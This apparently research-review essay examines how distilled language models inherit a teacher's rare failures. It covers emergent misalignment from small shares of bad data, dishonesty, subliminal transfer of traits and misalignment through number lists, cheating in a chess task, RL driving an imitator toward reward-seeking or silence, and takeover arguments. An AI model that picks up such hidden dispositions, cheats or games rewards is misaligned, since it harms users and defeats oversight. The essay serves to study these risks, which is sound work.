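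A student can produce a response that it has never seen. In fact it has to do this nearly all the time, because long responses hardly ever repeat. A classic estimate, named after Good and Turing, puts a number on this. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, use it for natural language:

$$\text{probability of something unseen} \approx \frac{\text{number of items seen exactly once}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

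If all 100,000 responses in a dataset are different, the estimate puts nearly all of the teacher's probability on responses outside the dataset. The student then has to generalize even to produce an ordinary refusal. The estimate also works for kinds of behavior. If a developer sorts 1,000 responses into kinds and three kinds have only one example each, about 0.3% of the teacher's responses probably belong to kinds missing from the dataset.

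When the teacher's outputs include no examples of a rare failure, the student's behavior depends on related examples. A student that has seen thousands of helpful chemistry answers and thousands of refusals could write a harmful chemistry answer without having seen one, depending on which requests it has learned to refuse. Hinton's digit classifier could likewise recognize a 3 without having trained on any. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) note in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that language models can use the same mechanism for contexts that share structure, which allows accurate predictions in rare ones. They compared two OLMo 2 models of different sizes and found rare contexts where the two agreed closely because both could copy from earlier in the text.

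Logit distillation makes the student less dependent on which responses the teacher wrote, because it also trains the student on the teacher's small probability of opening with "Sure". But if no response in the dataset complies, the student still doesn't see the text that would follow "Sure", and the signal is noisy. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured which tokens contribute most to the KL between teachers and students from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. When the measurement covered the whole vocabulary, common tokens such as "the" and the comma contributed disproportionately, even where they made no sense in context. This didn't happen when it covered only the most likely tokens. The signal from a teacher's small probability of complying is therefore mixed with a lot of disagreement about irrelevant words.

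### An experiment with a known language

LeBrun and colleagues studied how well language models learn rare sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they couldn't check this directly on English. Instead, they trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output at temperature 0.85 as a language in which they could compute the exact probability of every sequence.

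The students were a small and a medium GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network. Each trained on 1 million sequences from the known language, and the test used 500,000 new ones. With $p$ for the true probability and $q$ for the student's, the error on a sequence $x$ was

$$\text{error}(x) = \log q(x) - \log p(x)$$

which is negative when the student gives the sequence too little probability.

The students underestimated the probability of the test sequences on average. Any imperfect student would, because the average error over samples from the known language is minus the forward KL divergence, which is positive unless the student matches the language exactly. The informative results are which sequences the students underestimated most and where the missing probability went.

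Underestimation was worst for the rarest sequences. Rare sequences tend to be long, which lets small errors at each token add up, but the students' errors on long sequences were larger than this would predict. By about the fifth pass over the data, the medium GPT-2 had almost exactly the right probabilities for the sequences it had trained on, including rare ones, but not for new ones. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the errors, but they then leveled off, and they persisted in pretrained models too.

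LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability outside the most common sequences, which had not received it. They damaged each test sequence with up to 30 successive edits, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The medium GPT-2 trained on 30 million sequences gave too little probability to the intact sequences, about the right amount to slightly damaged ones and far too much to badly damaged ones. It also overestimated the probability of random strings of tokens. The student's rare outputs therefore included too few of the language's rare sentences and too many malformed sequences.

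This fits the outcome in which a student fails in ways of its own, but it doesn't show that students fail less often than their teachers. The errors are measured on individual sequences, while a failure rate adds up the probabilities of many sequences. If a teacher's compliance rate of 0.1% is split equally between two wordings, and the student gives 0.099% to one and 0.001% to the other, the student complies exactly as often as the teacher. Yet its average error is −1.6, an underestimate by a factor of five on geometric average. The students were also small even for 2022, and they learned isolated sentences instead of answers to requests.

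### Newer experiments with known languages

Zucchet and colleagues ran a similar test with a language in which each word depends only on the two before it. They took the word statistics from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Like LeBrun's students, the transformer assigned probability to continuations that the language doesn't allow. Among equally common contexts, the errors were larger where more words could follow.

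Zucchet and colleagues measure this ambiguity by the exponential of the entropy, which is roughly the number of options. A teacher that refuses a request 99.9% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time has 1.008 options, and one with an 80–20 split has 1.65. By this measure, a teacher's near-certain refusals should be easy to learn, and its behavior on borderline requests harder. Access to the true probabilities instead of sampled words helped considerably in ambiguous contexts but made almost no difference in near-certain ones. This suggests that logit distillation would improve on sequence distillation mainly for borderline requests.

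LeBrun and colleagues had found larger errors in languages with lower entropy. That result and the seemingly opposite one from Zucchet and colleagues could both be right, because they rest on different comparisons. LeBrun and colleagues compared whole sequences across several languages, and a sequence with a given small probability is more unusual in a low-entropy language. Zucchet and colleagues compared single contexts within one language. In both experiments, students gave too much probability to text the teacher would almost never write.

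Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied the effect of sample size by training 20,000 small GPT models on two known languages. They measured diversity by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. Models trained from random weights were too varied with the fewest samples and mostly too narrow with more. Models that had first learned to favor a few common tokens were too narrow. In all the experiments, more data moved diversity toward the target.

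They also fine-tuned four existing language models on people's answers to opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's typical diversity was within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. But small datasets could reduce diversity. Qwen3.5-2B started near the human level and lost more than half of its diversity on one survey early in fine-tuning.

A student can match its teacher's diversity in this sense more easily than it can match the teacher's rare failures. If we sort answers only into safe responses and compliances, two answers from a teacher that complies 0.1% of the time have a 99.8% chance of being the same kind. For a student that never complies, the chance is 100%, so losing the behavior would hardly change the measure.

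### How much bad data is enough?

Some experimenters choose how many failures to include in the training data. Most of this work follows Betley and colleagues' 2025 discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad examples. They then asked the resulting models 44 questions that might bring out malicious or illegal suggestions. Such answers appeared when 25% of the health advice in training was subtly wrong, but for code they appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. At smaller shares, the measured rate of such answers was zero.

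The models had changed internally well before that. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and found a feature linked to toxic characters. Its activity rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data. They warn that 25% is not a safe limit. When all the advice in training was wrong, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This matters for filtering because the errors a filter misses are likely to be subtle.

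A score of zero can also mean that the test used the wrong prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when it was told to format its answers as Python strings. With that formatting, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code, and some misalignment remained when the share was 5%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

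The two papers represent different kinds of teacher. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers to the same kind of question, as a teacher with scattered lapses would. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the bad answers came with a cue that the good answers lacked, such as code or fish, as they would from a teacher that fails consistently on one kind of prompt. These student models learned to associate the failure with the cue, so diluting the bad data mostly hid the failure.

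Honesty may be more fragile. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues added bad medical advice to general instruction data and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Compared with the original models, honesty scores with 1% bad data fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports substantial dishonesty from 1–5% bad data and a milder effect at lower shares.

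Hu and colleagues' second test, which measured deception, gave a weaker result. Qwen's deception rate was 18.9% after training on clean data, 22.8% with 2% bad data and 26.3% with 20%. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 prompts, so the increase at 2% would be about seven answers. Llama's rate showed no clear trend. It was 25.7% with clean data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

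In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of incorrect data from 10% to 90% in four subjects with GPT-4o. Their graphs show clear moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect, and none at any share for code. But they tested at temperature zero, where a failure with a 1% probability at the decisive token never appears. Their text also contradicts itself on whether 10–25% incorrect data does any harm.

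The share of bad data may be too crude a measure. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to individual training examples and concludes that sorting them into benign and malign misses key aspects of the misalignment.

None of these experiments shows a student failing at the same rate as its training data. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code was almost always well behaved in ordinary conversation, and 1% bad medical advice made Qwen noticeably less honest about other things. But these tests measured how far the bad behavior spread to other questions. The share of failures in the data could still predict how often a student repeats the same mistake on the same kind of question. The smallest share tested, 1%, is also ten times the rate of full compliance in the running example.

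### Training on the outputs of earlier students

Developers sometimes use a student's outputs to train the next model. Skobelev and colleagues cite Shumailov and others (2024), who found that repeated training on model-generated data removed the tails of the original distribution, an effect called model collapse.

Sampling alone can eliminate a rare failure or make it more common. In a simple model, each student in a chain trains on 1,000 responses from the one before and copies their proportions exactly. If the original teacher fails 0.1% of the time, 37% of chains have lost the failure after one generation, and 84% have after ten. A lost failure can't return, because no later dataset contains it. But the average rate over all chains stays at 0.1%, so in the 16% that still have the failure, it is about six times as common on average. Rare good behavior, such as correctly refusing an oddly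 worded request, disappears in the same way. Real students generalize and give some probability to responses absent from their data, so they could bring back a lost failure or invent another.

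## What imitation theory guarantees about rare events

Suppose a teacher fails once in a million responses, and training brings a student to within 0.01 nats of it. The student could still fail in almost 1% of its responses, about ten thousand times as often as the teacher, even though 0.01 nats is an excellent match by ordinary standards.

### How much failure a small KL allows

To see why, sort all possible responses into failures and safe responses. If the teacher fails with probability $p$ and the student with probability $q$, forward KL (the average over the teacher's outputs) splits into three parts:

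$$\text{forward KL} = \left[\,p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right] + p\,K_{\text{fail}} + (1-p)\,K_{\text{safe}}$$

The bracket compares only the two failure rates. $K_{\text{fail}}$ is the KL between the models' distributions over failures, and $K_{\text{safe}}$ is the same for safe responses. Neither can be negative, so the bracket can't exceed the total, which means that grouping outcomes can't increase KL. Reverse KL, which averages over the student's outputs, splits the same way with the two models swapped.

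With $p$ at one in a million, the first term in the bracket is about −0.00001 and hardly matters. That leaves

$$-\log(1-q) \lesssim 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \lesssim 1-e^{-0.01} \approx 1\%$$

For reverse KL the condition is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le 0.01$$

When $q$ is small, the second term is close to $-q$, and the left side is roughly $q\,(\log(q/p) - 1)$. At $q = 0.00157$ the logarithm is 7.36 and the product is 0.01, so the student's failure rate can reach about 0.16%. This ceiling is lower because reverse KL penalizes responses the teacher rarely gives. The same calculation for other totals gives these ceilings:

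| Total KL in nats | Highest student failure rate under forward KL | Under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.011% | 0.0038% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 76% |

Small average mismatches can produce the larger totals. A mismatch of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. Similarly, if the mismatch averages 0.01 nats over all prompts but falls entirely on the 1% that are dangerous requests, it averages 1 nat on those requests.

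A student's failure rate reaches a ceiling only if its entire mismatch with the teacher consists of extra failures. A low KL doesn't rule this out, though much of a real student's mismatch is probably in wording. To guarantee that this student fails at most twice as often as its teacher, total forward KL would have to be below about 0.0000003 nats, or total reverse KL below about 0.0000004 nats.

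### How errors compound

Long tasks add another problem, because one mistake can take the student into situations missing from its training data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the student's error rate in the situations that the teacher encounters, and let the task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

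$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because the chance that the student departs from the teacher at some point, at most $T\varepsilon$, is multiplied by the up to $T$ steps on which it may then incur the full penalty. With an error rate of one in 10,000 steps and a task of 100 steps, the extra penalty can be as high as 1, compared with 0.01 if errors didn't compound.

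*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example in which the worst case does occur. The predictor errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous answer. When it has to build on its own answers, an exact formula gives about 29 wrong answers in 100.

Their remedy, DAgger, resembles on-policy distillation. The student acts, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached, and the student trains on all the examples collected so far. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the error rate in the situations the student reaches, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterward. When the teacher can repair the damage quickly, $u$ is small and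 the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. When it can't, as when a user has already read instructions for a weapon, $u$ can be as large as $T$.

### Later bounds for log loss

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts wrong actions. Language models train on log loss, which scores the probability of the teacher's action, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this gives a better guarantee. Suppose the student is chosen from a finite set $\Pi$ of possible models and the teacher is one of them. Then with $n$ independent teacher responses, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

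$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$D$ is the Hellinger distance between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Its square is the sum over all responses of the squared difference between the square roots of the response's probabilities under the two models. The bound doesn't depend on response length as long as the size of $\Pi$ doesn't grow with it.

Foster and colleagues showed that when a teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the student's loss of reward shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. When the teacher samples its responses, as language models do, the loss may shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$. If every step can earn reward, the number of examples needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

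For rare failures, the guarantee is weak even when its assumptions hold. Grouping responses into failures and non-failures can't increase the Hellinger distance $D$, so the student's failure rate $q$ and the teacher's rate $p$ satisfy $\sqrt q \le \sqrt p + D$. If the teacher fails once in a million responses, guaranteeing that the student fails at most twice as often requires $D^2$ below 0.00000017, and the bound then requires about 12 million responses times $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, counting every possible setting as a separate model makes that logarithm about 11 billion, for a total of around $10^{17}$ responses. This count is crude, and real networks learn from far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they learn the rare failures correctly.

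The guarantee also depends on the teacher being in $\Pi$. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example where this assumption fails. The paper constructs cases in which some available student is close to the teacher, but log-loss training selects a student whose squared Hellinger distance from the teacher is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text. In the worst case, no method that adds up a loss token by token can avoid this, even if the student acts and the teacher corrects it. Another estimator can avoid it in principle, but is computationally impractical.

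### Ten decisions at 1%

Small failure rates also add up when one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. If a task requires ten independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of failure, all ten succeed with probability $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%. So the task fails 9.6% of the time.

Some training schemes combine many calls to a weak model into a stronger system, train a new model to imitate that system, and repeat. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worried that reliability would drop with every round. He proposed reliability amplification, in which three sampled copies of the model discuss the question, propose answers, and vote. If the copies that haven't failed can recognize a good answer, the group fails only when at least two copies fail. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the group fails on about 0.03% of decisions, and a ten-decision task fails about 0.3% of the time.

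Voting works only if the copies fail independently. It helps if a student fails at random in 1% of its responses to every prompt, but if the student fails every time on 1% of prompts, all three copies will agree on the wrong answer on those prompts. On a prompt where each copy fails 60% of the time, majority voting raises the failure rate to 65%. Copies that give good answers also need some way to recognize other good answers. In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree that both are good, the vote may not single out the bad one.

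### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action its teacher might take. The imitator starts with a set of candidate models of the teacher, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each teacher action it observes. At each step, it ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it.

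For each possible action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any plausible candidate assigns to it. Suppose two candidates remain. One predicts that the teacher refuses a request 99.9% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time. The other predicts refusal 99% of the time, a partial answer 1% of the time and no compliance. The imitator refuses 99% of the time and never complies or partly answers on its own. The remaining 1% of the time, it asks the teacher to respond.

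The imitator asks for help less often as its candidate models come to agree. In a toy simulation, an imitator with about half a million candidate models chose restaurant features for a travel agency's clients, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

Their Theorem 5 bounds the probability of a bad event. Fix a number of steps $t$, and let $B$ be any set of $t$-step histories of actions and observations, such as all those containing some disaster. Let $E$ be the event that the true teacher is among the plausible candidates at every step. Write $P_{\text{im}}$ for probabilities when the imitator runs and $P_{\text{te}}$ for probabilities when the teacher acts throughout. Then

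$$P_{\text{im}}(B \cap E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_{\text{te}}(B)} - 3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_{\text{te}}(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

$$s = |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the true teacher's prior weight. The theorem assumes that the set of candidates is finite or countable and contains the true teacher. It also assumes that the environment and the teacher are "fair", meaning that neither reacts to whether the imitator or the teacher chose an action. Since a separate theorem shows that $E$ fails with probability at most $\alpha/w$, the full probability of $B$ is at most the bound plus $\alpha/w$.

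The formula is useless for an event as common as one in a million. Even in a very favorable case, with one step, two actions, $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the right side comes to about 68,000, while a probability can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only if the event's probability under the teacher is less than about $10^{-428}$. So the theorem shows that the bound for the imitator goes to zero as the event becomes less likely under the teacher, but very slowly.

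The proof contains a more encouraging inequality. While the true teacher is among the plausible candidates, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action without asking than the teacher is to choose it. If we include the times the imitator asks, the action's probability is at most $1+\theta$ times the teacher's, where $\theta$ is the chance of asking. If $\theta$ never exceeded 1% over 100 steps, no history could be more than $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, times as likely as it is under the teacher. The general bound is much weaker because Cohen and colleagues could limit the amount of asking only on average, and a bad event might consist of exactly the histories in which the imitator asks a lot.

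Ordinary distillation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It produces one network, not a weighted set of alternatives. Because the softmax makes that network's probabilities sum to 1, the student has to divide all its probability among possible responses even when it is unsure what the teacher would do. A student smaller than its teacher usually can't represent the teacher exactly, and once deployed it normally answers without consulting the teacher. Developers could fix this lack of consultation more easily than someone imitating a human could, because a teacher model is always available, but calling it costs some of the money that distillation was meant to save.

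Even if every condition held, the theorem would guarantee only that events unlikely for the teacher remain unlikely for the student. If a teacher complies with one dangerous request in a thousand, its student would still inherit that rate.

### Would a good imitator of humans be safe?

Some researchers think imitation offers much broader protection when the teacher is a person. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction.

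1. A sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
4. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation, and easy to tell from a human.

So an advanced imitator would be unlikely to do this. They then answer six counterarguments, including one that the AI researcher David Krueger made in 2019. In their reconstruction, his argument has four premises.

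1. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. An imitator will probably find that some of the human actions in its data are most simply described as optimal ways of accomplishing X.
3. In similar situations, it will then pursue X optimally instead of as a human would.
4. The optimal way to accomplish X typically involves taking control of humanity, to make sure of X.

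Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third premises. Humans have never pursued a goal by first taking over the world, so even their most careful work is easy to distinguish from optimal planning in Krueger's sense. A predictor also has to fit all of its data, and a model on which people act like people in most situations but like optimal planners in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. A dataset containing only optimal actions might mislead the imitator, but Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could assemble one, since humans generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

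Krueger's original worry was somewhat different, and he was quite unsure how much it mattered. He thought an imitator of human decisions should learn something like the planning that produces them, but might get the details wrong. For example, a person might plan only a few months ahead, and the imitator might learn to plan without that time limit. Cohen and Hutter answer that training favors explanations that fit the data better, so an advanced learner will probably make any small change that improves the fit.

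That answer works when the two versions differ on the training data. If the person and the unlimited planner act alike in every training situation, training won't correct the mistake. If they differ in one situation in a million, training may correct it very weakly. Suppose the person would be certain to make a particular choice in that situation, but the imitator gives it a probability of only 0.1%. This adds about 0.000007 nats to the imitator's average loss. The first premise of Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore needs an imitator that is accurate even in rare situations, particularly those where taking control is possible. A low average loss doesn't establish that. Their appeal to simplicity might, but whether large neural networks favor the simple explanation they have in mind is an empirical question.

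Cohen and Hutter's argument also doesn't carry over to most distillation, where the teacher is another AI system. They think reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners could be very dangerous. The fact that humans have never taken over the world is no reason to think a student faithfully imitating such a teacher is safe.

### Adding reinforcement learning to an imitator

Developers often train an imitator further with reinforcement learning (RL), which raises the probability of outputs that earn reward. To keep the model close to where it started, they commonly subtract a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL from the original model, averaged over the new model's outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty:

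$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. A response with zero probability stays at zero, but a rare one can grow very quickly. If a one-in-a-million failure earns $10\beta$ more reward than the safe responses, its odds increase by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and it becomes a 2.2% failure. With an advantage of $14\beta$, it becomes the typical behavior at 55%.

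The penalty measures the distance from an imitation of a trusted teacher, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. It would still offer some safety if it measured the distance from the teacher itself. In the earlier example, the student fails 1% of the time and its teacher fails once in a million. Making failure certain takes $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats of KL from the student and $\log 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8$ from the teacher. An RL process limited to 5 nats from the student could therefore make it fail every time, while the same limit measured from the teacher would cap the failure rate at about 41%. If the teacher never fails, a student that fails 1% of the time is still only 0.01 nats away by forward KL, but the KL needed to move from the teacher to any policy that ever fails is infinite.

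Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the teacher and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that has fitted the data well so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward. The two programs make the same predictions before the event, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about one millionth of the weight of the first.

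RL can find that small probability and increase it. The theorem shows that, once a simple unprecedented event occurs, some policy gets nearly maximal reward while its KL from the imitator stays below a small constant plus the lengths of a few short descriptions, including those of the event and the reward. In the 20-bit example, switching to the new policy adds about 14 nats of KL, and following it afterward adds little more. The KL required doesn't depend on how safe the teacher was. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and this raises the required KL extraordinarily slowly.

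This partly supports Krueger, since even an ideal imitator assigns some probability to simple reward-seeking behavior in new situations. But it doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's argument about pure imitators. An imitator that only samples from its predictions would rarely act on such a small probability, whereas RL searches for the behavior.

The theorem's imitator can't be built, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They used RL to train the model to play a teacher talking to a pupil, and rewarded it when the pupil's replies sounded positive. A copy of Mixtral without the RL training played the pupil. One version of the teacher was limited to a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original model over a whole 256-token conversation, and another to 20 nats. The 20-nat version learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and the scoring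 model gave its empty replies a neutral 0.5. The teacher's first few silences used up much of the KL limit, but further silences added little. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat version's 85% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the trained model was more than 10 nats from the human data while staying within 10 nats of the imitator. Giving the model longer conversations with the same total KL budget didn't make silence less frequent, which is why they advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, though. Silence is harmless, and its simplicity doesn't come from earning a lot of reward, as it does for the theorem's policies.

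Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL penalty from the cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. As long as the true teacher is among its plausible candidates, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the teacher does, so the RL-trained model's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the teacher. Keeping the model within 5 nats of the imitator therefore also keeps it within 5 nats of the teacher. But the model would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where the outcome could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

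## Dispositions that pass through harmless-looking data

The calculations so far assume that a failure reaches the student through something related to it, such as an example in the data, the teacher's probability for it, or similar responses from which the student generalizes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Students trained on lists of numbers came to share their teacher's preference for owls, and the same method also passed on misalignment.

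### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it or by telling it in a system prompt (a standing instruction) that it loved owls. They had this teacher continue lists of numbers, discarded every completion that broke a strict format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, such as "285, 574, 384". When asked about its favorite animal, this student named owls much more often than the original model did. A control student, trained on numbers from the original model without the prompt, didn't acquire the preference. Results were similar for other animals and trees.

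In the misalignment experiment, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. In a more realistic version, a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers kept only the reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

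Later experiments measured how often students showed the teacher's trait. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a malicious system prompt, and 29.55% of the student's valid answers were misaligned. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. They made a teacher that tried to cheat in every game and trained students on its number sequences, using its probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating trait.

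Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the traits in the data, either by reading it or by asking language models to classify it. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that has detected such a trait, a search for the system prompt that best predicts a dataset. The search recovered a prompt beginning "You have a profound admiration and love for eagles" from numbers generated by an eagle-loving teacher.

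### Why one training step pulls the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it.

The argument is short. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output on some input. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

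$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is a squared length, so it can't be negative, whatever the input is about. It is zero only if the teacher's new trait leaves its outputs on that input unchanged.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows what can happen after many steps. Suppose its fondness for owls is $a$ and its number output is $2a+b$. The teacher's training raises $a$ by 1, which raises its number output by 2. A student that trains only on the number output changes $a$ twice as much as $b$, because $a$ affects the output twice as strongly. It matches the teacher's output once $a$ has risen by 0.8 and $b$ by 0.4. The student then has 80% of the teacher's increase in fondness for owls, plus a change in $b$ that the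 teacher never had. In a model with different starting weights, the number output might be $-2a+b$ instead, and matching the same numbers would reduce that student's fondness for owls.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier. Unlike Hinton's student, which had trained on other digits, this one learned to classify digits without seeing any handwritten digits or the teacher's digit scores. Instead, it learned to match extra outputs that the teacher's training never targeted, on inputs of random noise. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyze this setup in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and find that transfer improves with the number of extra outputs, since a few outputs can reveal only a few of the directions in which training changed the teacher.

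The theorem doesn't establish how far the student will move. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first update, and that later updates may not stay aligned with the teacher's change. A large change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of that change.

### Does the student need the same base model?

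Cloud and colleagues found that a student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher picked up the teacher's preference if the student was also based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not if it was based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass preferences to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. According to the abstract of the 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the effect occurs only when the base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

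A shared starting point helps a lot, but later work shows that it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a preference for a particular animal. They then counted the students that showed a stronger preference for that animal than every control student. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students met this threshold, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% met it, with a median increase of only 0.8 points, though the largest was 61.1. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

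On-policy distillation on ordinary text also passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Developers usually distill a large model into a smaller one, which can't have the same weights, so these cross-model results matter more in practice than the strongest owl results.

### Correct answers from two teachers

Real distillation data also consists of useful answers rather than random numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a disposition could pass through such answers to students from other model families.

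The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-32B as teachers, using 22 first-person scenarios that another AI model had written and that each ended in a decision. One teacher learned to continue every scenario by accepting harm, and the other by avoiding it. They then tested the models on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of the test's scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. The teachers' general abilities hardly changed.

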